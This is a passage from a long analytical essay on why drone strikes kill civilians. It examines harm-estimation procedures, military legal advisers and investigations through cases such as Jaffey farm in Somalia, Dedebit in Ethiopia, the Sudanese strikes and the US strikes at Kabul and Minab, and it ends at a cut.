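Some critics think the procedure itself is part of the problem. An officer who has a cutoff value knows how many civilians a strike may be expected to kill or injure before anyone more senior has to review it, and can easily come to treat that limit as an allowance. The American terminology adds to this problem, because a strike expected to cause five civilian casualties would still be called "low" if the cutoff were five.

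The US military removed the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski, then head of Human Rights Watch's Washington office and a former human rights adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon maintained that its estimation process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with data from weapons and past strikes.

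Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* offers another defence, arguing that people who study only failed strikes overlook those where precautions worked. This point about method is fair, because an attack that an analyst postponed leaves no casualties to count. Field Artillery Association's *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today's Collateral Damage Problem* goes further and credits armed drones with dramatically reducing civilian casualties, but accepts that strikes still kill civilians partly because the estimation method has limits. Those gains, if real, come from a force with trained analysts, and an army that buys only the drone cannot assume it will achieve the same gains.

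Both the criticism and the defence depend on whether anyone checks the estimates afterwards. According to an argument in Defense Daily, if estimates are systematically too high, commanders give up strikes they could have made safely, and if they are too low, more civilians die than anyone approved. Comparing predictions with results would correct either error, but a force can't do that if it doesn't find out who died. For such a force, a written estimate would still be better than none, because an investigator could ask the officer who signed it how many people were in the target area and how the officer knew, although the officer could have recorded them all as fighters.

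### Do importing African forces have such a procedure?

None of the African importers appears to have published a method for estimating harm to bystanders from its drone strikes. This is weak evidence that they lack one, since armed forces rarely publish such methods. The US manual was marked as not approved for public release. The Nigerian air force's failure to answer questions about Rukubi does not settle the matter either.

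The pattern of strikes is a little more informative. In addition to the two Burkinabè cases, Drone Wars UK lists reported drone strikes on markets in Ethiopia and Sudan:

- Alamata, in Tigray, in December 2021, with at least 28 dead;
- Goro market in Khartoum in September 2023, with at least 46 dead;
- Aboja market, also in Khartoum, on 9 January 2024, with at least 23 dead, and again three days later, with at least 18 dead;
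- a market and a health centre in Zibist, in Amhara, in November 2024, with at least 43 dead.

By the second strike on Aboja, the Sudanese army should have known that people traded there. It is unlikely that an effective estimate of civilian harm limited these attacks. But the list contains only strikes that harmed civilians, so it cannot show how many strikes such estimates prevented. An army may also have a procedure for estimating harm that its commanders ignore.

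Written limits on explosive weapons have a precedent in Africa. The African Union's former mission in Somalia had a policy on indirect fire (mortars and artillery). The policy belonged to a multinational mission and did not cover armed drones, so it is weak evidence of how national armies use them.

A government that wanted its own method would also need data on its bombs. The American tables cover only munitions in the US inventory, and even allies have to ask for access. NATO acknowledges that technical data on a weapon typically stays with the states that use it and may not be available to other members. An African buyer of the MAM-L would have to get the radius from the Turkish manufacturer, Roketsan, or measure it by setting off some of its own bombs on a test range. It is unclear whether Turkish sales contracts include the data.

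## Legal advice, chain of command and investigation

Analysts' reports and harm estimates only inform the commander, who decides whether to approve a strike. A legal adviser should test them beforehand, and an investigator from outside the strike team should find out afterwards whom the weapon killed. The adviser and the investigator both need a record of who decided what. In March 2024 Turkish-made bombs killed 23 civilians on a farm in Somalia, and the public still does not know which country's personnel released them.

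### What Article 82 requires

The duty to have military lawyers is fairly recent. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 contain nothing like it. *Role of legal advisers in armed forces* (Draper, 2010) credits it to Canadian experts at meetings that the ICRC convened from 1971 to 1973. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on applying the Conventions and the protocol and on teaching them to the troops.

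The protocol covers wars between states, and most African drone strikes happen in civil wars. But according to the ICRC's *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, the duty is now customary law for states in both kinds of conflict, and no party can excuse a violation by saying it had no lawyer. Even the United States, which has never joined the protocol and objects to much of it, accepts this article.

States can largely choose where to put their legal advisers. Some appoint them at nearly every level of command, others only at senior headquarters and military academies, and others call them in as needed. Dinstein (2021), in *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*, reads the article as attaching advisers to commanders in the field. On the ICRC's looser reading, an air force with a few lawyers in the capital has arguably created the post that the treaty requires, even if none of them ever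 reviews a drone strike. But a planned strike beside a village seems a clear case of when advice would be "necessary".

### What an adviser can ask, see and refuse

Most of a legal adviser's useful questions before a strike are about facts, such as who identified the targets as fighters, how that person would know, when anyone last checked, what people have used the building for this week, and what the force would lose by waiting until morning. The adviser also checks that the officer approving the strike has the authority to approve it. A good intelligence officer could raise all of this, but the officer who proposed the target may not want to.

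Once the drone is overhead, the adviser's usefulness depends largely on access to the video. An adviser in the operations room can see a child walk into the yard, but one on the telephone hears only a description, which may already be wrong. In Uruzgan, the people analysts had called "children" were being described as "adolescents" by the time the helicopters attacked, and a lawyer who heard only the later word would have had less reason to object. Article 82 gives advisers no right to see the video or any other evidence. A missile's flight is too short for a legal discussion, so an adviser does better to agree conditions with the crew in advance, such as holding fire if anyone leaves the mosque.

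Article 82 does not give the adviser a veto either. The ICRC stresses that advisers do not replace commanders, who remain responsible for the decision. An adviser who thinks an attack is unlawful can say so, ask for the objection to be recorded and, in some forces, take it to a more senior lawyer. Whether that last option exists depends on the chain of command. Some states place advisers solely under the commander they advise, while others also give the defence ministry's legal department overall direction of their work. An adviser whose next promotion depends on the commander needs considerable courage to object.

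### Chain of command and the duty to investigate

Under customary law, commanders are criminally responsible if they knew, or had reason to know, that subordinates were committing war crimes and did not take reasonable steps to stop the crimes or punish the subordinates. A "responsible chain of command" therefore needs someone above the crew who can stop an attack and may face trial for failing to do so. The December 2025 text by the GGE on LAWS relies on such a chain to make individuals accountable for what autonomous weapons do.

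To establish what a commander knew at the time of a strike, an investigator needs records from that time: the video, the radio or chat log, the harm estimate, and the name of the person who approved the strike. An organisation chart cannot establish this. With an autonomous weapon, the investigator also needs the target profile and the limits on area and duration that somebody entered. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates in September to keep provisions requiring these weapons to be traceable. The weapon's log could show what the sensor detected and when the weapon fired, but not why an officer had sent it to that area.

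The approving officer has to be senior enough to refuse a strike requested by troops under fire, and the investigator has to be senior enough to question the approving officer. A lieutenant who interviews a general will probably just repeat the general's account. The investigator should also be independent, meaning that neither the investigator nor any of their superiors took part in the strike. This is difficult for a small force, because if a single squadron flies all of a country's armed drones, everyone who can interpret the video may be a colleague of the crew.

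International law contains few details on how to investigate. Geneva Academy's *Guidelines on Investigating in Armed Conflict* (2019), a presentation, describes some of the obligations as implicit and notes that there are no clear standards for when an inquiry must begin. It also distinguishes administrative inquiries from criminal ones. An administrative inquiry can establish what went wrong and correct the procedure, while a criminal investigation has to prove that a particular person is guilty. An army that holds only administrative inquiries may punish nobody, and one that holds only criminal investigations may leave a faulty procedure in place if it acquits the suspect. Geneva Academy's *Guidelines on Investigating Violations of IHL* (2019), a project that the ICRC joined in 2017, responded to wide differences in state practice.

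The December text included a duty to investigate incidents but set no deadline and did not require the findings to be published, so an army could comply by holding an inquiry that the victims' families never hear about.

### Lawyers and courts in African forces

The importing militaries have lawyers. Nigeria's army and air force each have a directorate of legal services, and courts-martial can try their officers. Mali and Burkina Faso have military tribunals, and a military court in Mogadishu tries Somali soldiers and suspected members of Al-Shabaab. But military lawyers are no help to a drone crew if they work only on matters such as desertion cases and contracts, and it is much harder to find out whether any of them reviews drone strikes beforehand. The official accounts of Tudun Biri and of the Burkinabè market strikes leave that open.

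Military justice in the region can move quickly when investigators know whose soldiers were present. In August 2021, Ugandan troops serving with the African Union mission killed seven civilians at Golweyn, in Somalia's Lower Shabelle region. By November, a Ugandan court-martial in Mogadishu had convicted five of the soldiers. They had been on foot, and survivors and other troops could place them at the scene. A drone crew is far away, so witnesses on the ground cannot tell who is flying the drone. The Nigerian army admitted that the Tudun Biri drone was its own, but no verdict is publicly known.

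### Jaffey farm, 18 March 2024

During Ramadan in 2024, Somali forces fought Al-Shabaab near Bagdad, a village in Lower Shabelle. Amnesty International reconstructed what followed from remote interviews with 12 people, satellite images, medical reports, and photographs of victims and weapon fragments. At about 7.30 p.m. a drone strike destroyed a mosque in the village. An eyewitness said Al-Shabaab fighters were in Bagdad during the clashes, but Amnesty could not establish whom the strike targeted or whether it killed anyone. Many residents then fled to Jaffey farm, about three kilometres to the west.

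A first strike hit the farm at around eight. About half an hour later, a second one hit people who had come from two neighbouring villages to help. The two strikes killed 14 children, five women and four men, and injured 17 others. All the victims belonged to the marginalised Gorgaarte clan. One farmer, Maalim Adan Hussein Hassan Adow, was away that evening and lost his wife, three of his children, two nephews and a sister.

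Amnesty International's weapons investigator identified the fragments as parts of MAM-L bombs, which points to a TB2. This is good evidence of the weapon and aircraft type, although it comes from photographs. There is almost no evidence about why the crew attacked the farm. The crew may have mistaken people leaving a village at night after a battle for retreating fighters, had the wrong coordinates, or seen the children and attacked anyway. Whoever holds the video could probably rule out at least one of these explanations.

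The next day Somalia's information ministry announced that an operation with "international partners" had killed more than 30 militants in Bagdad and another village, 15 of them in an air strike in Bagdad. On 5 April Amnesty International wrote to the Somali and Turkish governments to ask which country's forces had controlled the drone. Neither had replied when Amnesty published its findings and called on both to investigate the strikes as war crimes. Gabobe (2025) reported in *Turkish drones are fueling a Somali shadow War* that there had still been no accountability by September 2025.

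### Who was flying

US Africa Command, which also carries out strikes in Somalia, denied responsibility for the strike, according to New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024). That leaves Turkey and Somalia, and accounts conflict on how the two share the work.

| Who gave the account | Who flies the drones | Who supplies the targets |
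|---|---|---|
| Turkish government, to UN experts in 2022 | Turkey | — |
| Ahmed Malim Fiqi, then Somali interior minister, in 2022 | Turkish forces | Somali commanders |
| A Somali government source, to Amnesty International | Somalia's intelligence agency | — |
| Two security sources, to the Washington Post in 2024 | Turkey, apparently | — |
| Two Somali intelligence officials, to Gabobe | Turkey | Somalia's intelligence agency |

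Most likely, a Turkish crew struck a target that Somali intelligence had supplied. However, only the Washington Post's sources were talking about 18 March, and they spoke of "a Turkish drone", which could also mean a Turkish-made aircraft with a Somali crew. Turkey had a reason to answer as it did in 2022, because handing over the drones would have broken a UN arms embargo. The Security Council lifted the embargo on Somalia's government in December 2023, so the 2022 answer is weak evidence of who was flying in March 2024.

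If the two countries did divide the work, each had only part of the information a legal adviser would need. The Somali agency knew how reliable its informant was, and the Turkish crew knew what was on the screen. Each could have assumed that the other had confirmed that the people at the farm were fighters.

Somalia has a duty to investigate despite the doubt. Customary law obliges a state to investigate war crimes committed on its territory or by its own forces, and the December text of the GGE on LAWS similarly covers violations "by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction". Turkey's duty is easier to evade because it depends largely on whether Turkish personnel took part, and the two governments are the ones who know whether they did.

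### When nobody can say who approved an attack

The families have nobody to send a claim to. An elder of the Gorgaarte clan told Amnesty International that their priority was to learn why the strikes had happened, and that they also needed compensation. A prosecutor cannot charge a commander without knowing which country's chain of command to look in. The two militaries cannot correct the mistake if neither accepts that it made one. If a bad informant caused the strikes, the same person may still be supplying targets.

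Unclear responsibility also distorts the public record. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, counted 20 US strikes in Somalia in 2022 and 47 in 2023. New America found that most of the increase came from "alleged" strikes, which rose from 7 to 32, while strikes the United States had acknowledged rose only from 13 to 15. Many of the alleged strikes were on the list because Somali officials had mentioned "international partners", even though no source named the Americans. Airwars deliberately includes uncertain cases so that it can ask the US military about each one, but some of these strikes were probably Turkish or Somali.

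Other strikes may go uncounted. Jaffey farm is the only Somali entry in Drone Wars UK's incident table. Gabobe describes two more strikes from the same three years that residents or officials attribute to Turkey. One killed nine people at a bus station in Mubarak in September 2022, and the other killed seven young people, five of them minors, in Quracley in January 2023.

On 21 May 2026 an air strike in Somalia's north-eastern Bari region killed a pregnant woman and her three children. Early reports, such as *Suspected US or UAE Airstrike Kills Pregnant Woman and Three Children*, named the United States or the Emirates as suspects. A Somali diplomat threatened legal action but could say only that a foreign military partner had carried out the strike (Somali Guardian, *Four civilians killed in northeastern Somalia airstrike as civilian toll rises*). Six months later, weapons experts working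 with The Guardian identified the fragments as Turkish MAM-series munitions, and one thought they were consistent with a strike by a TB2 drone (Garowe Online, *Turkish-Made Missiles Identified in Deadly Somalia Airstrike, Investigation Finds*, 2026).

The next day a Turkish government office that counters disinformation denied that Turkey's armed forces had carried out any operation or that the strike had involved Turkish aircraft or munitions, according to Haberler's *DMM, Somali'de Türk SİHA ve mühimmatının kullanıldığı iddialarını yalanladı* (2026). If the experts are right about the fragments and Turkey's forces were not involved, someone else with Turkish bombs carried out the strike. Somalia also has TB2s, according to Garowe Online.

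The same doubt can arise over an attack on a political rival. In September 2026 the regional government of Jubaland blamed Turkey and Somalia's federal government for a strike on the home of a general who opposed the federal leadership. The general survived. Turkey did not acknowledge the strike, and no verified evidence identified the aircraft, according to Garowe Online's *From Libya to Somalia* (2026).

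### Whether lawyers restrain commanders or reassure them

Sceptics doubt that more lawyers would help, because advisers often approve what commanders have already decided. David Kennedy, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Of War and Law* (2006) that armed forces have learned to use the law of war to plan and defend violence, and that officers who can call an attack lawful may feel less responsible for the deaths. The proportionality rule makes approval easy because it sets no numerical limit on civilian harm, so a lawyer under pressure can nearly always justify an attack.

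The American record in Somalia gives this view some support. On 1 April 2018 a US drone strike killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam Shilow Muse. The military's investigation file, obtained by The Intercept (2023), shows that after months of preparation the team rushed the attack and argued about how many people were in the vehicle. Mother and daughter survived the first missile. The team took them for a single "survivor" running away and fired again, according to The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. The next day US Africa Command announced that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. Nobody was found guilty. The force had plenty of lawyers, analysts and written procedures. Another US strike in Somalia killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children, according to The Guardian (2026).

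But nobody can tell from a death toll what a lawyer advised, or how many other attacks lawyers had stopped. Laura Dickinson, an American legal scholar, interviewed US military lawyers who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan for *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010). She found that they could influence commanders, especially when they worked closely with the troops, were committed to the rules and were backed by a legal hierarchy of their own. Her interviewees had an interest in thinking that their advice mattered, but the conditions she identified are plausible. They suggest that appointing a lawyer will change little in a force that keeps the lawyer away from operations.

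The 2018 case also shows that records are useful even when no one is punished. Investigators wrote down what the team had seen and argued about, so outsiders could compare the file with the announcement that five terrorists had been killed. For Jaffey farm, outsiders have fragments, witnesses and a press statement. If Turkish crews strike the targets that Somali intelligence supplies, a Somali legal adviser would meet few of Dickinson's conditions, because Turkey could control the crew, the video and the final decision to fire.

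## Lack of capacity or lack of restraint

Better analysts, harm estimates and legal advice save civilians only if the commander wants to avoid killing them. The Nigerian army said it had mistaken the worshippers at Tudun Biri for bandits. An army that makes such mistakes needs better information, but information alone will not restrain an army that knows it is bombing civilians. A large targeting staff does not guarantee that civilians will be spared either. On 28 February 2026 the United States, which has more targeting staff than any African importer, hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, with two cruise missiles. Both points cast doubt on the premise that weak targeting institutions cause the harm.

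### Error, indifference or intent

A strike that kills civilians may be explained as an error, as indifference or as a deliberate attack. These explanations differ over what the people who approved the strike would have done if told in time who was on the ground. If it was an error, they would have held fire. If they were indifferent, they would have fired anyway, or had made sure that nobody would tell them. Permissive rules can have the same effect as indifference, for instance by counting everyone at a market in insurgent territory as a collaborator. In a deliberate attack, the people who approve the strike do so because civilians are there, perhaps to punish or drive out a community they associate with the enemy.

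Only error is straightforwardly a problem of capacity. An indifferent commander can overrule an analyst, and a commander who wants to kill civilians could use pattern-of-life intelligence to learn when the market is fullest. But the explanations overlap. A government that has read years of reports about mistaken strikes and still hires no analysts has made a choice, and its crews may keep making honest mistakes as a result.

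Outsiders can rarely see into the control room, so they have to infer what the attackers believed from what they did.

| Evidence | If it was error | If it was indifference | If it was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strikes recur | Nobody learned what the earlier strikes had hit | The force heard about the earlier deaths and changed nothing | The same community or type of site keeps coming under attack |
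| A second strike hits rescuers | The crew still takes everyone for fighters | The crew fires without looking again | The crew waits for people to come and help |
| The site is known to be civilian | The records are wrong or out of date | Nobody bothered to check the records | The attacker chose the site for that reason |
| Conduct afterwards | Admission and correction | Silence, or a claim of dead terrorists | Denial, and more attacks on the same people |
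| Conduct at close range | Soldiers spare civilians they can see | Mixed | Soldiers kill civilians they can see |

One piece of evidence seldom shows which explanation is right. Suppose an investigator initially considers error, indifference and intent equally likely, and guesses that a second strike on rescuers follows 20 per cent of errors, 40 per cent of indifferent attacks and 60 per cent of deliberate ones. Learning of a second strike should raise the investigator's probability of a deliberate attack from 33 per cent to 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6), or 50 per cent. These percentages are invented, but any plausible ones would leave a lot of doubt. Several independent pieces of evidence can reduce that doubt much further.

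Conduct at close range is probably the most informative evidence of whether a force lacks capacity or restraint, because a soldier standing in front of someone does not need an image analyst to identify them. The army's reported execution of 223 villagers therefore matters for judging the drone strikes in Burkina Faso.

### Dedebit, 7 January 2022

In early 2022 Ethiopia's federal army was fighting Tigrayan forces in the north of the country. On the night of Orthodox Christmas, three bombs hit the grounds of an elementary school in Dedebit, in north-western Tigray, where displaced people were sleeping in a school building and under plastic sheeting. Human Rights Watch (2022) interviewed a survivor, relatives of other victims, aid workers and medical staff, and verified 38 photographs and six videos.

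The evidence about the weapon is strong. Displaced people and aid workers collected guidance fins and pieces of the bomb's body that are unique to the MAM-L, the Turkish bomb that also killed people at Jaffey farm. The researchers think this version had an enhanced-blast warhead, which kills over a wide area with a pressure wave, because victims had crushed limbs and severe blast injuries. The evidence about who dropped it is circumstantial but good. Ethiopia's government was the only party to the war that had acknowledged owning drones, and the monitoring group PAX had identified a TB2 at one of its air bases. According to the BBC's *Tigray conflict*, the government had not confirmed using its drones.

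The displaced community listed 53 people who died immediately. One child was dead on arrival at the hospital in Shire and three other people died there, which brings the toll to at least 57. Drone Wars UK puts it at 56 to 59. Of the 53 listed, 15 were children and 18 were over 50, so at most 20 men and women were of the usual fighting age.

The crew may have made an honest mistake. At night, plastic sheeting hides the people under it from a thermal camera, and the crew could have taken rows of new shelters inside a fence for a military camp. Witnesses had heard artillery north-west of the town in the preceding weeks. But aid workers had registered 3,463 displaced people in Dedebit six weeks earlier, and commercial satellite images from early December show crowds inside the school compound. Watching the compound by day would probably have corrected any mistake. The law also requires an attacker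 who is in doubt to presume that a school is not in military use.

Human Rights Watch concluded that the repeated strikes and the lack of any evident military target "strongly suggest that the attack was deliberate". The lack of a target is weaker evidence than it seems, because Tudun Biri had no military target either, and the army said it had struck there by mistake. The survivor recalled that the first two explosions were at most 30 seconds apart and that the third came a minute later. Those intervals are too short for a return strike on rescuers, and all three bombs may have followed from a single decision.

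The places the bombs hit are stronger evidence. One bomb struck a school building and the other two struck separate groups of tents, and each laser-guided bomb has to be steered to its aim point. Whoever approved the strike was apparently attacking the whole compound, so they either believed that everyone in it was a fighter, did not care who was there, or knew that civilians were there. Human Rights Watch treats both reckless and deliberate attacks as war crimes, so its finding of an apparent war crime is better supported than its inference about intent.

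### Later strikes in Amhara

A peace agreement ended the Tigray war in November 2022. By August 2023 the army was fighting the Fano, a militia in the neighbouring Amhara region, and its drones were again killing civilians. Drone Wars UK lists these among the reported strikes:

- a primary school in Wadera district on 6 November 2023, where seven people died, three of them teachers;
- a high school's computer centre in Addis Alem on 26 November 2023, with five wounded;
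- an ambulance in Wegeltena on 30 November 2023, with three to five dead;
- people near Sasit on 19 February 2024, with at least 30 dead, including 16 members of a family returning from a baptism;
- a school in Kewet on 12 May 2024, during a parent-teacher meeting, with two to seven dead.

Poor information could explain some of these strikes. A crew might mistake a large family on a country road for fighters on the move. The evidence for individual strikes is also uneven. Only ACLED's record supports the one in Addis Alem, and the table does not establish whether fighters were using any of the schools. But schools do not move, so they are easy to put on a no-strike list. Three strikes on schools in little more than six months suggest either that there was no such list or that nobody with authority insisted on using it.

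The government's conduct after earlier strikes supports the same conclusion. When a strike on a nursery school in Mekelle killed at least four people in August 2022, the government accused Tigrayan forces of staging civilian deaths. Either it believed this and had no reason to correct anything, or it did not and chose to carry on. Taken together, the Ethiopian strikes are most consistent with indifference, although some may have been errors and a deliberate attack is a real possibility at Dedebit.

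### Two air campaigns in Sudan

In Sudan, two forces with very different institutions use drones in the same war. The army has a professional officer corps and has had an air force since the 1950s. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF) grew out of the Janjaweed militias of Darfur and began the war without an air force. If weak institutions were the main cause of civilian deaths, we would expect the army to conduct its strikes noticeably more carefully than the RSF.

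There is little sign of this. The army's drones reportedly hit Aboja market in Khartoum twice within three days in January 2024. In June 2025 a strike on a hospital in Al Mujlad, in West Kordofan, killed more than 40 people, according to the head of the World Health Organization. The hospital was in territory the RSF held, and Emergency Lawyers, a Sudanese rights group, blamed an army drone.

The RSF's record is at least as bad. In September 2025 a drone hit a mosque in El Fasher, which the RSF was besieging, and killed more than 70 people at dawn prayers. On 4 December 2025 drones struck a kindergarten in Kalogi, in South Kordofan, and then the hospital to which people were carrying the wounded. The WHO counted 114 dead, 63 of them children, and reported at least three strikes on the hospital. Sudanese officials and doctors blamed the RSF. Some drones in this war only fly to preset coordinates,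 so perhaps nobody was watching the strikes on video, but in that case somebody chose the hospital's coordinates and kept using them.

Misidentification is an even less likely explanation for the 29 strikes on power and fuel sites that the UN attributed to the RSF in the autumn of 2026, because mistaken strikes would rarely hit the same kinds of site so many times. A power station can be a lawful target if it supplies the enemy's military, so these attacks were not automatically unlawful.

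The RSF's conduct on the ground also points to intent. After capturing El Fasher in October 2025, its fighters filmed themselves shooting unarmed people at close range. The UN human rights office has documented reprisal killings by the army and its allies too, which makes it harder to blame all the army's strikes on poor video.

Only about a quarter of the drone strikes that ACLED logged in Sudan in early 2026 are known to have caused civilian casualties. That share would presumably be higher if both forces simply wanted to kill as many civilians as they could, although many deaths go unrecorded.

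Comparing the two forces is only a crude test of whether institutions matter, because they fly different drones and carried out different numbers of strikes. But the Sudanese cases do show that a force with an older and larger military organisation can still bomb hospitals and markets.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

The US drone strike in Kabul came during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. US forces had received intelligence warnings of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. On the day of the strike, US drones followed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker who was driving one. The people watching interpreted ordinary errands, such as loading what his colleagues later said were water containers, as preparations for a bombing. One missile killed Ahmadi and nine relatives at the family's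 home.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented the main findings that November, but the full report stayed classified. Said found no violation of the law of war and attributed the deaths to errors in execution, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. A child was visible on the video two minutes before launch, although Said thought this was easy to miss at the time. His recommendations included better information sharing within the strike team, a review of how crews check for civilians, and a "red team" to argue against the prevailing assessment. In December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone.

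This looks like an error. The military fired a single missile and admitted its mistake within three weeks, but only after the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the strike "righteous" and journalists had reconstructed Ahmadi's day. The finding that nobody broke the law also deserves some caution, because it came from an inspector general, who is a senior officer of the organisation under review.

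The team behind the Kabul strike had hours of video and far more support than an African drone crew is likely to have, so a shortage of staff does not explain the mistake. But no one on the team had the job of questioning its conclusion. A phone call to Ahmadi's employer might have saved the family, but the team feared an imminent attack and did not know whom it was following.

### Minab, 28 February 2026

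On the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. A UN fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026).

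The school shares a block with buildings that the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard uses. Just Security notes that those buildings were a lawful target. The school was once part of the same base, but The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says satellite images show that by about 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance. The American targeting database still listed the school as part of the base.

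Some people in the US military apparently knew that the intelligence was out of date. According to press reports summarised in a July letter from 25 senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a digital tool with no connection to the targeting database. Others reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the databases also contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

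*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to compare a database entry with a recent satellite image, checking 1,000 entries would take about 333 hours, or less than one working week for ten people. Harder targets would take much longer, and the planners presumably considered many sites that they never struck. But the senators said planning the war took weeks, so a basic check of the first day's list seems to have been feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

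### What part AI and staff cuts played

The role of artificial intelligence in the Minab strike is less clear. US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps staff find and manage targets. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that a common human error was a more likely cause than new technology. By September, an unreleased Pentagon review had reportedly found that outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff and reliance on Palantir's system all contributed (IBTimes UK, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

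These accounts may be compatible. If a database lists a school as a barracks, software that relies on it can pass the mistake on faster than a person would, and staff who trust the result have less reason to check the satellite image. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the US military's early experiments with AI in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

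The staff cuts bear more directly on the premise. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that US Central Command, which ran the operation, had reduced its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. In 2025, the Pentagon had also wound down a wider programme to protect civilians. Officials who spoke to ProPublica believed that the programme would have reduced the harm. They may be right, but former staff tend to believe in their own work, and a larger team might not have caught one wrong entry in a database that other people maintained.

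The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor, so the reported causes come from leaks. Some of the leakers may have had reason to blame another office or the software. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, according to members of Congress whom Cohen cites. By early July the military had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Crust News relayed an October Bloomberg report that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to hold the investigation's report until after the 3 November elections.

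In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It judged that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", and the US State Department dismissed the report as not credible, according to Crust News. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, wrote that the mission thought US forces had targeted the school building intentionally, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. Even if the missiles were aimed at the school, the planners may not have known children were inside.

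On the leaked evidence, the Minab strike was an error that indifference made much more likely. Nobody has shown that the commanders wanted to hit a school, but they reportedly went ahead to save time despite warnings that their information was old.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Kabul and Minab show that strong targeting institutions are not sufficient to prevent this kind of harm. At Minab, the correct information was already somewhere in the organisation. An analyst's work protects people only if it reaches the person who approves the strike and that person is willing to wait for it or call off the strike because of it.

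Large institutions are not strictly necessary either, since a small force with good local knowledge can get a strike right, and any force can refuse to fire near villages. They are more plausibly necessary for the strikes that most African drone forces carry out, which target people in inhabited areas, often based on a report from somewhere else. A force that does this regularly needs some way to find out who is there and tell the person deciding whether to strike.

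Public evidence is not enough to establish how many deaths weak institutions have caused. Lists of civilian deaths leave out attacks that a force called off. A fair test would compare one force before and after it hired analysts, or two forces with different staffs that used the same drones in similar places. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Outside investigators can usually gather evidence from the victims' side of a strike but not from the control room, so they can often establish who died and which bomb killed them, but seldom what the crew believed. Governments that explain a strike have a reason to call it a mistake, because admitting a crime would be more damaging. Even for Tudun Biri, the best African example of misidentification, outsiders rely largely on the army's account. In Ethiopia and Sudan, the attacks on schools, hospitals and markets are easier to explain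 by a lack of restraint than by a lack of analysts. Weak institutions probably make errors more common, but the evidence does not establish that they cause most of the deaths.

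## Whether the law asks less of a weaker military

An army that kills the wrong people because it has no analysts may argue that it did everything it could. This can be a real defence, because the law requires only feasible precautions, and a precaution that is routine for the US Air Force may be impossible for the army of Burkina Faso. If a force's duties depend on its means, one with a weaker targeting institution seems to owe civilians less.

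### What "feasible" means

The ICRC takes its definition of a feasible precaution from the UN protocols on mines and incendiary weapons. A precaution is feasible if it is "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A military does not have to give a warning by telephone to a village that has no network. Military considerations may excuse a crew from watching a compound for an hour while the men inside are shooting at its own troops. Humanitarian considerations can require more precaution, so a planned strike on a crowded place calls for more checking than a strike on a lone truck in the desert.

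Commanders may rely on the information reasonably available to them, but the ICRC holds that they must do everything feasible to obtain it and keep it current up to the launch. The law does not specify how certain they must be. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single fixed threshold of certainty for attacking a target.

The word "available" creates a problem for civilians. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I agrees with a delegate who said that verification depends largely on the "means of detection available to the belligerents". *On a Differential Law of War* (Blum 2011) points out that the commentary does not say whether a state has to acquire such means. If it does not, an army without image analysts or intercepted calls would have less to do before it fires.

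A lack of resources excuses less than it seems to when an army has armed drones, because a drone is itself a means of detection. Watching a market for another two hours uses fuel and the crew's time, and telephoning the village head costs almost nothing. A shortage of money can excuse an army for having no round-the-clock analysis, but hardly for failing to look or ask. The ICRC also argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking a precaution that another weapon or method would have allowed. By the same reasoning, a drone's inability to question residents does not excuse an army that could have sent a patrol to do so.

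### Inexperienced crews over Mekelle

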